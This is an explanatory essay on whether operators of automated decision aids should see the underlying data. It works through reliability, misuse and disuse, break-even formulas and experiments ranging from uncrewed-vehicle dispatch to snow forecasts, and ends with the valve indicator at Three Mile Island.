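# Giving operators access to underlying data when automated decision aids are unreliable

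## What goes wrong when an operator sees only the recommendation

An automated decision aid gives a person a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommended action. Air traffic controllers use aids that predict when two aircraft will come too close, military operators use aids that propose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and clinicians use aids that suggest a treatment. These aids are often right but sometimes wrong, so the operator, the person who makes or approves the decision, has to judge in each case whether to follow the advice. That requires something to check the advice against, most obviously the underlying data, also called raw data, which are the measurements and other inputs from which the aid derives its output.

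A laboratory task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem. The operator must send one of two uncrewed vehicles to a search area. Each vehicle has three scores: travel time, how easily third parties can discover it, and fuel use. Lower is better on all three, and their weights vary by mission. A map shows hazards such as thunderstorms, which change one of a vehicle's scores only if they are on its path. An aid called the Recommender takes all this into account and recommends the better vehicle.

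Suppose travel time carries 80% of the weight, so that the faster vehicle is the right choice. The aerial vehicle needs 20 minutes and the ground vehicle 26, but a thunderstorm on the aerial vehicle's path will add 14 minutes to its trip, for a total of 34. The Recommender has missed the storm, so it compares 20 with 26 and recommends the aerial vehicle.

If the screen shows only the words "aerial vehicle", the operator has no grounds for objecting, because the recommendation looks the same whether or not there is a hazard on the route. If the screen also shows the map, the operator can see a hazard symbol on the aerial vehicle's route, with a T for time and the number 14 beside it. The operator can then work out with a single sum that the ground vehicle will arrive first.

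Participants in the experiment always had the map, so the bare screen is a simplified version of their task, but real systems have come close to it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person got, though advisers had the authority to overrule it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the system presented its outputs in ways that made it hard for advisers to judge whether a category was accurate or suited the person. A better screen would not have solved every problem, because advisers also had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

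### The stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which of a system's functions to automate and how far. It divides these functions into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. In the vehicle task, collecting the weather reports is acquisition, working out the travel times is analysis, naming a vehicle is decision selection, and dispatching it would be implementation.

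*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a scoping review of AI tools for checking patients' medicines, applies the same division to hospital admissions. Compiling the patient's medication history is acquisition, spotting discrepancies is analysis, and resolving them is decision selection. Updating the medication list or informing the care team would belong to implementation.

Information automation covers acquisition and analysis. It gathers, filters or organises data and leaves the choice to the operator. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, also counts transforming data and checking their integrity as information automation. Decision automation ranks the options or recommends one. The chapter also reproduces a ten-level scale, which runs from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human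 intervention. The levels in between include aids that offer a complete set of alternatives, aids that narrow them to a few, and aids that suggest a single alternative, as the Recommender does.

A single scale of this kind doesn't show how much of the earlier stages the operator can still see. *Algorithms in the court*, a 2023 paper about automating parts of judges' work, grades each stage separately. At a low level of automated acquisition, the computer gathers the information, displays it and offers filtering. At the full level, it gathers, filters and prioritises the data but displays none of them. By that grading, removing the map from the vehicle task changes the system a good deal, even though the Recommender still only recommends. The operator still makes the final choice but has no part in the work leading up to it, where the Recommender went wrong.

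### Reliability, misuse and disuse

An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which its output is correct under stated conditions. Suppose the Recommender gets eight of ten missions right, and the two it gets wrong are the only two with a storm on the route. Its reliability is 80% overall, 100% on clear routes and zero in storms. An operator who knows only the 80% figure cannot tell whether the mission on the screen has a clear route or a storm.

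An aid can also make the right recommendation from inaccurate information, and studies differ on whether to count this as correct. If the Recommender had accounted for the storm but added 10 minutes instead of 14, it would have compared 30 minutes with 26 and correctly recommended the ground vehicle. Gegoff and colleagues count such a case as unreliable because the information was inaccurate, whereas *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later experiment with much the same task, counts it as reliable because the recommended vehicle was the right one. The reliability figures in the two papers therefore measure slightly different things.

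Operators can rely on an aid too much or too little. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse", and said that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Experimenters now tend to define both terms more narrowly so that they can count cases. Misuse is accepting the aid's output when it is wrong, such as sending the aerial vehicle into the storm, and disuse is rejecting the output when it is right, such as refusing the aerial vehicle on a clear day when it is faster.

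Automation bias is the general tendency to follow an aid without adequately weighing other available evidence, whereas misuse occurs in a particular case. The FAA chapter describes automation bias as using automation as a rule of thumb instead of actively seeking and processing information, and links it to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator accepts a recommendation without cross-checking it or despite contradictory information, as when the operator approves the aerial vehicle with the storm symbol in plain view. In an error of omission, the operator does not notice a problem when the automation fails.

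That definition requires other evidence to be available. An operator who sees only a vehicle's name and accepts it has misused the aid, but has not shown automation bias in the strict sense. Telling that operator to be more vigilant would achieve little. If the operator can also see the map, wrongly accepting the recommendation may well be automation bias, which training or a better layout might reduce.

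On accountability, the EDPS paper concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, no matter who signs it. The paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

### Counting accepted and rejected advice

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Here they are for an imaginary operator over ten missions, with an aid that is right in eight.

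| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is correct (8 cases) | 6 hits | 2 cases of disuse |
| Recommendation is wrong (2 cases) | 1 case of misuse | 1 correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, here 1 out of 2, or 50%.

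Neither rate means much alone, because an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and a correct rejection rate of zero, and an operator who rejects everything has the reverse. Total accuracy can also mislead. The operator in the table chose the right vehicle in 7 missions out of 10 (six hits and one correct rejection, since with two vehicles rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one). Accepting every recommendation would have given 8 out of 10, because the operator caught one bad recommendation but also rejected two good ones. The lower total may still be the better result if misuse loses a vehicle and disuse wastes a few minutes.

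The same arithmetic shows what an operator can achieve with nothing but the recommendation. Such an operator cannot tell right advice from wrong, and can only choose how often to accept. Call that share *p*. On average the hit rate will be *p* and the correct rejection rate 1 − *p*, so the two always add up to 100%, and any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. If the aid's reliability is *r*, the expected share of right choices between two options is

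*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*).

If an aid is right 80% of the time and an operator accepts 80% of its advice at random, their combined accuracy is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, which is worse than the aid alone. As long as the aid is right more than half the time, an operator with no other information does best by accepting every recommendation (*p* = 1), which only matches the aid's own accuracy, *r*.

To accept more of an aid's correct recommendations while also rejecting more of its wrong ones, operators need information that differs between the cases where the aid is right and the cases where it is wrong. Sometimes they already have it, for example because they saw a storm through the window. Otherwise the display has to provide it. Researchers use sensitivity (d′) to measure how well an operator tells good advice from bad, and response bias (c) to measure a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting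 advice.

The published hit rates also need some care because the two papers define a hit differently. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* defines it as the table does, as a correct recommendation that the participant accepted. Gegoff and colleagues also required participants to state whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and counted an acceptance as a hit only if that answer was right too. Both papers define a correct rejection in the same way.

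### Inputs, reasoning and statements of reliability

A display can add three things to a bare recommendation, and they help with different problems.

An aid can show the operator its inputs. In the storm case, these are the two vehicles' travel times, the weights, and the storm with its 14 minutes. The operator can use them to rework the problem independently and discover that the recommendation left out the storm, but this takes effort. The inputs can also be wrong. The FAA chapter gives the example of an aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft by combining two kinds of radar. A failure could come from either radar or from the algorithm that combines them, and the user needs to be able to tell whether the fault is in the input or elsewhere.

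A display can show the aid's reasoning, meaning the steps from the inputs to the recommendation. The fuller of the two displays that Gegoff and colleagues built has a bar for each vehicle on each capability. Each bar shows the original score and the amount the Recommender added or subtracted for a hazard, and a symbol above it marks any hazard the Recommender counted. If the Recommender misses a storm, no symbol appears, and the operator can notice the omission only by seeing the storm on the map. Without the map, a bar that reads 20 minutes with no symbol above it looks like a clear route, and the display may even make the bad recommendation more convincing. The EDPS paper describes a similar risk with explanations of AI systems in general, which is that a coherent account can lend legitimacy to a flawed model.

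Operators may also be told how reliable the aid is, either through a general statement such as "right in 80% of missions" or through confidence information, which is the aid's own estimate, case by case, of how likely its output is to be correct. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the Recommender labelled itself "highly" or "somewhat" confident on each mission, and participants learned in training that the labels stood for 90% and 60%. Such a label can help an operator decide when to look harder, but not what to look for. If the aid estimates its confidence from the same inputs as its recommendation, that estimate won't drop because of a storm the aid failed to detect. The paper also separates confidence from warnings about the inputs, such as a note that fog may affect a vehicle's speed in some uncertain way. With this kind of warning, the operator knows that one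 input is uncertain but must still work out whether the recommendation holds.

Researchers often call all of this transparency, meaning information that shows what an aid is doing and why. The term is so broad that it can obscure what an experiment compared. In both vehicle experiments, every participant had the map at every level of transparency, so the "high transparency" display mainly added the aid's reasoning to inputs that were already there. The findings are therefore only indirect evidence of what happens when an operator gains access to data that was previously hidden.

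The FAA chapter suggested in 2003 that designers could let users monitor an automated system by giving them the raw data it processes. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, wrote that designers who cannot guarantee reliable decision automation should let users inspect the raw data. The evidence since then is mixed. Some studies found that fuller displays made operators more accurate, while others found no benefit or found that operators simply agreed with the aid more often.

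## Deciding whether operators need the underlying data

Access to the underlying data gives operators a chance to catch the aid's errors, but it also gives them more reasons to overrule an aid that is right, and checking takes time. Rovira and colleagues advised designers to let users inspect the raw data after running an experiment that compared information automation with decision automation when each was wrong. Two earlier experiments had made much the same comparison, in air defence and in the cockpit.

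### Wrong information and wrong advice

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave participants an air-defence task in which they had to identify and engage aircraft. An imperfect aid supplied either status information about a target or a recommendation about its identity. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) report in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that the aid's errors did more harm when it made a recommendation than when it supplied status information. Participants who had only status information still had to decide for themselves.

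Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which they ran into icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which reports what is happening, and nine had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

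The status display was the safer of the two, but it still did some harm. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) reports a similar harm from an even simpler kind of information automation, a head-mounted display that showed participants where to look for targets, for instance with an arrow or a small map. A wrong cue lowered accuracy by about 13%, whatever its form. Some participants may have followed the cue blindly, while others may have distrusted it and fallen back on their own searching, which was right only 65% of the time.

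A status report or cue is itself the output of an algorithm, so an operator who sees it without the measurements behind it is in much the same position as one who sees only a recommendation. Information automation therefore does not guarantee access to the underlying data, although it often leaves more of the data visible.

Rovira and colleagues used a more realistic task with 18 participants. A map showed enemy units, friendly units and a headquarters. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it, while also handling a separate communications task. The information automation listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with the relevant distances, but didn't recommend one. The decision automation had three levels: one ranked all the pairings, one showed only the top three, and one gave only the best pairing. The aid was right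 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

At 80% reliability, wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy under all three levels of decision automation, but not under information automation. Ranking every option gave no real protection compared with naming just one. Parasuraman, who worked on both papers, and his co-authors Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to what the operator still has to do. A list of distances doesn't rate the options or hide the raw data, so the operator still weighs the options independently. A ranking does the weighing for the operator, who gets out of the habit of questioning it if it is nearly always right.

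Accounts of the study differ on whether the aid improved accuracy when it was correct. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo write that it did, and that the gain grew with the level of decision automation. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, reports no significant gain over unaided performance. Both agree that a correct aid made decisions faster. Participants also rated their mental workload higher when they used information automation.

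At 60% reliability, information automation lost its advantage, and errors hurt performance under both kinds of automation. Part of the explanation may be that people were less inclined to follow decision automation because its frequent errors made them doubt it. The participants' trust ratings don't support this well, however. Hora de Carvalho reports that they did not differ significantly between the two reliability levels. The other part is that the information was less accurate. Someone who chooses carefully from a list that is wrong in 40% of cases will still choose badly in many of them, unless there is time to recalculate the distances from the map.

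These experiments are weaker evidence for showing operators the underlying data than they first appear. The participants who did better when the aid failed had information instead of a recommendation, and withholding the recommendation is a separate design choice. None of the three comparisons measured how much operators gain from seeing the data in addition to the recommendation.

### What rises and falls as automation does more

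Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the three above. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises when automation reaches a later stage or does more of the work within a stage. They then used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the ranking of the results. Tau is a correlation that runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

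| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with weaker situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing) and worse performance after a breakdown. The workload result was borderline, and two of the 12 experiments found a strong trend in the other direction. Researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the farther it falls.

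The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 is less conclusive than its size suggests because it comes from only two of the six experiments, neither of which is among the three described above.

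In this analysis, a breakdown also means that the automation stopped and the operator had to take over by hand, which is a different problem from a recommendation that appears as usual but is wrong. Onnasch and colleagues counted the acceptance of wrong advice under situation awareness, where the trend was weaker. They also examined whether better displays of the automated process softened the trade-off, and found no such relation. They were reluctant to conclude from so few experiments that displays don't matter, and that seems right. Their results are a good reason to keep operators involved in choosing an action, but don't show whether displaying the data is enough to keep them involved.

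### The 70% threshold

If errors are this harmful, a designer might ask how reliable an aid has to be to be worth having. The usual answer is about 70%, from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management*, a 2012 technical note for the FAA by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, describes how Wickens and Dixon arrived at that figure.

Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored a comparison +1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. They gave a few comparisons +2 or −2 because people performed significantly better or worse at that reliability level than at another level that already differed from the unaided condition. They fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability.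 The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77), below which an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

The most important limit on this figure is that it comes only from studies in which users had all the necessary raw data, with and without the aid. The threshold therefore applies to aids that supplement data people already have. It does not show that an aid that is right 75% of the time is good enough when the operator can't see the data. That operator can at best match the aid's 75%, and someone working from the data without the aid might well do better.

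The scoring was also coarse, because whether a difference is statistically significant depends partly on the number of participants. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which measure the size of a difference relative to the spread in the data. They found a crossover at 0.65 from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, close to the original but with a much wider confidence interval (0.39 to 0.72). Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

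Only two of the 12 studies had any negative effects, and both came from the same research group using very similar tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossover. The 70% figure is best read as a warning that an aid can be bad enough to make things worse, not as a standard for new systems to meet.

Operators may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*).

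### A break-even calculation

A threshold for the aid alone leaves out how well the operator can check it. Suppose there are two options, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right one. The aid is right with probability *r*. With the data in view, the operator catches a share *k* of its errors but also overturns a share *f* of its correct advice. (In the terms used for counting outcomes, *k* is the correct rejection rate and 1 − *f* is the hit rate.) The operator's accuracy is then

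*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*k*.

If an aid is right 75% of the time, an operator who catches 60% of its errors and overturns 5% of its correct advice will reach an accuracy of 0.7125 + 0.15, or 86.25%. That is more than 11 percentage points better than accepting all of the aid's advice.

If the same operator has an aid that is right 98% of the time, checking lowers accuracy from 98% to 94.3% (0.931 + 0.012). Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator catches 12 of the 20 wrong ones but overturns 49 of the 980 correct ones. The operator is as skilled as before, but there are far more correct recommendations to overturn by mistake than errors to catch.

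Checking raises accuracy as long as (1 − *r*)*k* is greater than *rf*, which we can rearrange as

*r* / (1 − *r*) < *k* / *f*.

The left side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. The right side is 0.6 / 0.05, or 12. Checking therefore helps if the aid is right fewer than 12 times for every time it is wrong, which means a reliability below about 92%. For checking to help with the 98% reliable aid, this operator would have to overturn no more than about 1.2% of its correct advice while still catching 60% of its errors.

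If *k* equals *f*, the break-even point falls to 50%. An operator who sees only the recommendations is in this position and does best by accepting all of them.

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reach the same conclusion for problems where an operator who rejects the advice must still find an answer. In their example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time, but a person who has spent time on the advice and rejected it is right only 40% of the time. Someone who accepts half of the advice at random is therefore right 55% of the time, less often than either the aid or the unaided person. Someone with some ability to spot errors, who accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, is right 66% of the time, which is better than working alone but still worse than accepting all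 the advice.

The 60% and 5% figures are illustrative but not far from what people achieve in the laboratory. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 people a version of Rovira's targeting task. The map was always in view, and participants could click a button to see the distances behind a recommendation. The study compared two genetic groups of 50 people, so each result has two values, one for each group.

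| Condition | Correct decisions in the two groups |
|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% and 82.5% |
| Aid right 100% of the time | 94.0% and 93.6% |
| Aid right 80% of the time | 89.9% and 87.6% |

With the aid that was right 80% of the time, both groups did better than the aid alone and better than they had without it. With the perfect aid, they still got about 6% of decisions wrong, because they overruled it or perhaps because they exceeded the ten-second limit. If they made the same share of errors when the 80% aid was right, they must have decided correctly in roughly 64% to 74% of the cases where it was wrong. That puts the break-even point at an aid accuracy of roughly 91% or 92%. Because everyone had the map, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from being able to check the distances.

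*k* and *f* can also change for the same person. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo argue that the rarer an aid's errors are, the more likely operators are to follow it uncritically. If the share of errors caught drops from 60% to 30% while the operator still overturns 5% of correct advice, the break-even point drops from 92% to 86%. A designer should therefore measure both rates at the reliability the real aid will have, because a test with many planted errors is likely to overstate how well the operator catches them.

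### When the two errors have different costs

So far every wrong decision has counted the same. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong recommendation costs *M* and overturning a correct one costs *D*. Checking now pays as long as

*r* / (1 − *r*) < (*k* / *f*) × (*M* / *D*).

For the operator who catches 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct advice, the break-even point moves as follows.

| Cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, compared with overturning a correct one | Checking pays if reliability is below |
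|---|---|
| One tenth | 54.5% |
| Half | 85.7% |
| Equal | 92.3% |
| Four times | 98.0% |
| Ten times | 99.2% |

With the 98% accurate aid, checking lowered accuracy by almost four points. But checking is still the better policy if accepting an error does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct recommendation. Over 1,000 cases, accepting every recommendation lets through 20 errors, or 200 units of harm. Checking leaves 8 accepted errors and 49 overturned correct recommendations, or 129 units.

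The consequences of errors can also differ between an aid's outputs. For a system that warns pilots of traffic conflicts, missing a conflict might be a hundred times as bad as making a needless turn. Wrongly accepting an alert leads to a needless turn, while wrongly dismissing one could lead to a collision. In that case, with the same *k* and *f* as before, checking alerts is worthwhile only if fewer than about 11% of them are genuine. When the system reports no conflict, the consequences are reversed, and checking is worthwhile until that report is right about 99.9% of the time. A single reliability figure averaged over both outputs would hide this difference.

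Wickens and Colcombe found that the mix of misses and false alarms matters even when reliability stays the same. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching a traffic display with an alert that was right 75% of the time. In one experiment the alert missed conflicts as often as it gave false alarms, and in the other it gave four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less readily with the alert that was prone to false alarms, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. They could see the traffic for themselves, so a false alarm prompted them to check it, while a miss gave them no prompt.

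### What a designer needs to find out

The designer should start with how reliable the aid is in each condition where people will use it. For example, the Recommender that is always right on clear routes and always wrong in storms gives 80% accuracy if storms occur in 20% of missions and the operator accepts all its advice. The operator from the break-even example gets 88% by checking every mission. Checking only when there is a storm on the route raises accuracy to 92%, because the operator no longer overturns correct advice on clear routes. The operator therefore needs the storm data most, and the other data may do more harm than good on clear routes.

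A reliability figure also depends on which cases are counted. Rein and colleagues examined the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. Its reliability was well above their 65% crossover when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone as a success, including pairs that were never very near each other, but well below it when they gave no credit for such pairs. A designer should count only the cases in which the operator would have had a real decision to make.

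The people who do the work and those who bear the consequences should decide how harmful each kind of error is, because any recommendation already depends on such a judgment. For example, a recommendation for surgery depends on how the harm of a needless operation is weighed against the harm of an untreated disease. A doctor who weighs them differently may agree with the diagnosis but reject the advice, and it would be odd to count that as a failure to use the aid properly. Seeing the diagnosis and the evidence for it lets the doctor find out which part they disagree with.

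Checking also takes time, which can outweigh its benefit. In the example with the 98% aid and losses weighted ten to one, checking reduced the total loss by 71 units over 1,000 cases, or 0.071 units per case. If overturning a correct recommendation wastes ten minutes (one unit), checking saves about 43 seconds per case, so a check that takes longer isn't worth making every time. Faster decisions were among the main benefits of decision automation in Rovira's experiment, and a slow check would remove that benefit.

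Finally, the designer needs to know how well operators do the task from the data alone. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports an experiment in which a highly reliable aid improved accuracy on a difficult task but made no significant difference on an easy one. An aid of low reliability was no better than having no aid on either task. Operators who can't do the task themselves will catch few of an aid's errors however much data they see, and no operator can catch an error that the data don't show. If operators do better from the data alone than the aid does, the designer should ask whether they need its recommendation.

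## Working out which errors the data can reveal

An operator's ability to catch an aid's errors depends partly on what caused them. A recommendation may be wrong because an input was bad, because the aid miscalculated from good inputs, or because accurate inputs and a sound calculation were not enough to predict the outcome. An operator who sees the inputs is well placed to catch a miscalculation but may have no way to catch the other two kinds of error.

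In the vehicle task, the Recommender miscalculates if it receives the storm report but does not add the 14-minute delay to the aerial vehicle's 20 minutes. The operator can see the same report on the map and correct the sum.

Now suppose that the weather service reports a delay of 4 minutes instead of 14. The Recommender adds 4 to 20 and recommends the aerial vehicle, because 24 minutes is less than the ground vehicle's 26. If the map shows the same report, an operator who repeats the sum will also get 24, and may well become more confident in the bad recommendation. A delay of 4 minutes looks as plausible as one of 14, so the operator needs information from another source to find the mistake, such as a message from another vehicle in the area. Common sense is sometimes enough to catch an error, as when the reported delay is minus 4 minutes.

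An aid's settings are inputs too. According to the FAA chapter, automation failures often come from errors in setting up the system. If the Recommender still has the weights from an earlier mission, it will recommend the best vehicle for that mission, which may not be the best for the current one. An operator who has read the current orders can quickly catch this error if the screen shows the weights.

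Finally, a storm may form ten minutes after the aerial vehicle leaves on a clear route. In that case, the data contained no error for the operator to find. The data can still show how close the decision was, since a margin of 6 minutes leaves less room for surprises than a margin of 60. The designer may also be able to add an input, such as the chance of storms over the next hour, so that the operator can foresee some of these cases.

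### Two experiments with a snow forecast

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, compared data that could expose an aid's errors with data that could not. Student participants decided whether a school should close because of snow. The rule was to close it for 6 inches or more. A fictitious forecasting service predicted the snowfall, the participant chose, and the screen then showed how much snow fell. Following the forecast led to the right decision 70% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. Each participant made ten decisions with only the forecast and ten with the raw data as well.

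The raw data consisted of four cues: temperature, humidity, barometric pressure, and a map showing whether the wind would carry the storm to the school. More cues pointing to heavy snow meant more inches of snow. Two cues meant 4 to 6 inches, for example, and three meant 6 to 8. Participants had a key to the icons, but nobody told them this rule.

In the first experiment, with 208 students, the cues always matched the forecast. If the service predicted 4 inches and 6 fell, the cues pointed to 4. The error came from the unpredictability of the weather, so participants could not detect it from the cues. In the second experiment, with 163 students, the cues matched the snow that fell, as if the service had good data but miscalculated. A participant who read the cues perfectly could have caught the errors.

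Short analysed data from 202 participants in the first experiment and 161 in the second, after excluding those who were right half of the time or less. In the results below, dependence means deciding in line with the forecast, and accuracy means making the right decision given the snow that fell.

| Effect of showing the data | Experiment 1: data match the forecast | Experiment 2: data match the outcome |
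|---|---|---|
| Trust in each forecast before deciding (six-point scale) | +0.39 (p < 0.001) | +0.62 (p < 0.001) |
| Dependence | +0.03 (p = 0.82) | −0.53 (p < 0.001) |
| Accuracy | −0.34 (p < 0.001) | +0.11 (p = 0.29) |
| Participants who preferred the version with data | 78% | 84% |
| Participants who thought that version more accurate | 55% | 63% |

The coefficients for dependence and accuracy are easiest to understand as log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, −0.34 would lower a person's accuracy from 70% to about 62%, and −0.53 would lower the share of forecasts a person followed from 85% to about 77%. The +0.11 for accuracy in the second experiment would raise accuracy by about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

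In the first experiment, participants departed from the forecast about as often with the data as without it, but with the data they did so more often when the forecast was right. One explanation is that ambiguous cues gave them bad reasons to overrule it.

Another explanation is that a participant's two blocks differed in their forecasts as well as in the presence of data, because each combination of reliability and display had its own fixed list of ten forecasts. Participants were especially reluctant to follow forecasts close to the 6-inch threshold. On Short's lists for the 70% reliable service, someone who ignored the data, did the opposite whenever the forecast was exactly 6 inches, and followed every other forecast would be 80% accurate in the block without data and 70% accurate in the block with data. With the 90% reliable service, that person would be 90% accurate without data and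 70% accurate with it. Real participants were less extreme, but the lists could account for some or even all of the harm.

If the lists did lower accuracy in the blocks with data, they may also have hidden a benefit in the second experiment, which used the same forecasts. Comparing the two experiments avoids much of this problem. Accuracy was somewhat higher when the data could expose errors, but the difference between the experiments was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

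The cues were also hard to use. Short reports that several participants found them confusing and that participants often did not interpret them as intended. Even someone who worked out the rule could be unsure at exactly 6 inches, where the ranges for two and three cues met and the right decision changed. In the second experiment, participants evidently saw reasons to doubt the forecast but could not reliably tell when doubt was justified. Trained forecasters might have done much better with the same information.

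Short concludes that a highly reliable aid does not need to show the underlying data. The experiments provide little support for this conclusion, because a block of ten decisions at 90% reliability contained only one wrong forecast, which gave each participant a single chance to benefit from the data. The participants' preferences don't settle whether such an aid should show the data either. Most liked having it, and more than half thought the forecasts that came with data were more accurate, although both versions were equally reliable.

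### Checking one source against another

The cues in Short's second experiment were always accurate, but real measurements can be wrong. An operator then needs a second source that does not share the fault.

The conflict predictor in the FAA chapter combines primary radar, which detects echoes from an aircraft, with secondary radar, which receives replies from the aircraft's transponder. Suppose the secondary radar misplaces one of two aircraft, so the aid predicts that they will pass 8 miles apart when they are on course to pass within 3. A controller who sees only the combined position will find the prediction consistent with it. If the screen can also show the position reported by each radar, the controller can see that they disagree. If the two positions agree but the prediction doesn't follow from them, the algorithm is more likely to be at fault.

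A disagreement between two sources does not show which is wrong. The controller could ask the pilot, or keep the aircraft further apart until the question is settled. Few controllers could compare two radar positions for every aircraft all day, so it makes sense for the system to compare them and flag large differences. The FAA chapter says that a system can check some of its own setup, but that independent equipment or procedures may be necessary. A check that relies on the same faulty data or code as the aid will repeat the aid's mistake.

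Two instruments may give independent readings of one quantity but not of another. Conventional primary radar does not measure altitude, so the controller gets it from the aircraft's transponder. The controller then has two sources for the aircraft's position over the ground but only one for its altitude.

Shared causes of failure can undo most of the benefit of a second source. If two sensors are each wrong 2% of the time and fail independently, both will be wrong at once in 0.04% of cases. If half of each sensor's failures instead come from a common cause, such as a shared power supply, both will be wrong in about 1% of cases, roughly 25 times as often. Showing the operator the same measurement on two screens adds no protection.

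### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A display can also present an assumption as if it were a measurement. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, but then failed to close. A light in the control room appeared to show that it had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications, and the reactor lost coolant through the open valve for more than two hours. The light had been installed after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier.

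No decision aid was involved, but an aid that received the same signal would have had "valve closed" as its input, and an operator who inspected that input would have seen the same thing. A designer should therefore find out whether each item of supposedly raw data comes from a sensor or from a command that is assumed to have worked.

An indicator of this kind is nearly always right. *Comments On Safety / Relief Valve Position Monitors* (Renberger, 1980), a utility's letter to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cites about 230 relief valve operations in this type of reactor, with five known failures to close properly. On those figures, a light driven by the command would be right about 98% of the time, but it would be wrong every time the valve stuck open, which is when operators most need it.

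After the accident, the NRC required plants to have either a reliable direct indication of the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow downstream of it. The NRC's *Accident Monitoring Instrumentation* (1995), a licensing file for the Beaver Valley plant, describes several such instruments. A switch on the valve's stem registers whether the valve is open. Temperature sensors in the discharge pipe detect escaping fluid, and the level, pressure and temperature of the tank that collects it provide a further check. An acoustic detector picks up the sound of flow. Steam rushing through a valve is much louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut, according to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute.

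These instruments differ in what they can show. At one of the Beaver Valley reactors, the temperature sensor sits on a pipe shared by all the relief valves, so it can show that one of them is open but not which one. The instruments may also share weaknesses. Renberger recommended separate power for the position indicator and the backup readings, so that a single failure could not remove them all.

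Additional instruments also have drawbacks. The Beaver Valley file is a request to drop the requirement for working acoustic detectors on the relief valves, on the grounds that the stem switches already met the NRC's rule. The existing requirement could have forced a reactor to shut down because a detector had failed, even though the operators could still see the valve's position. A designer who asks for a second source should also decide what operators will do when it fails.

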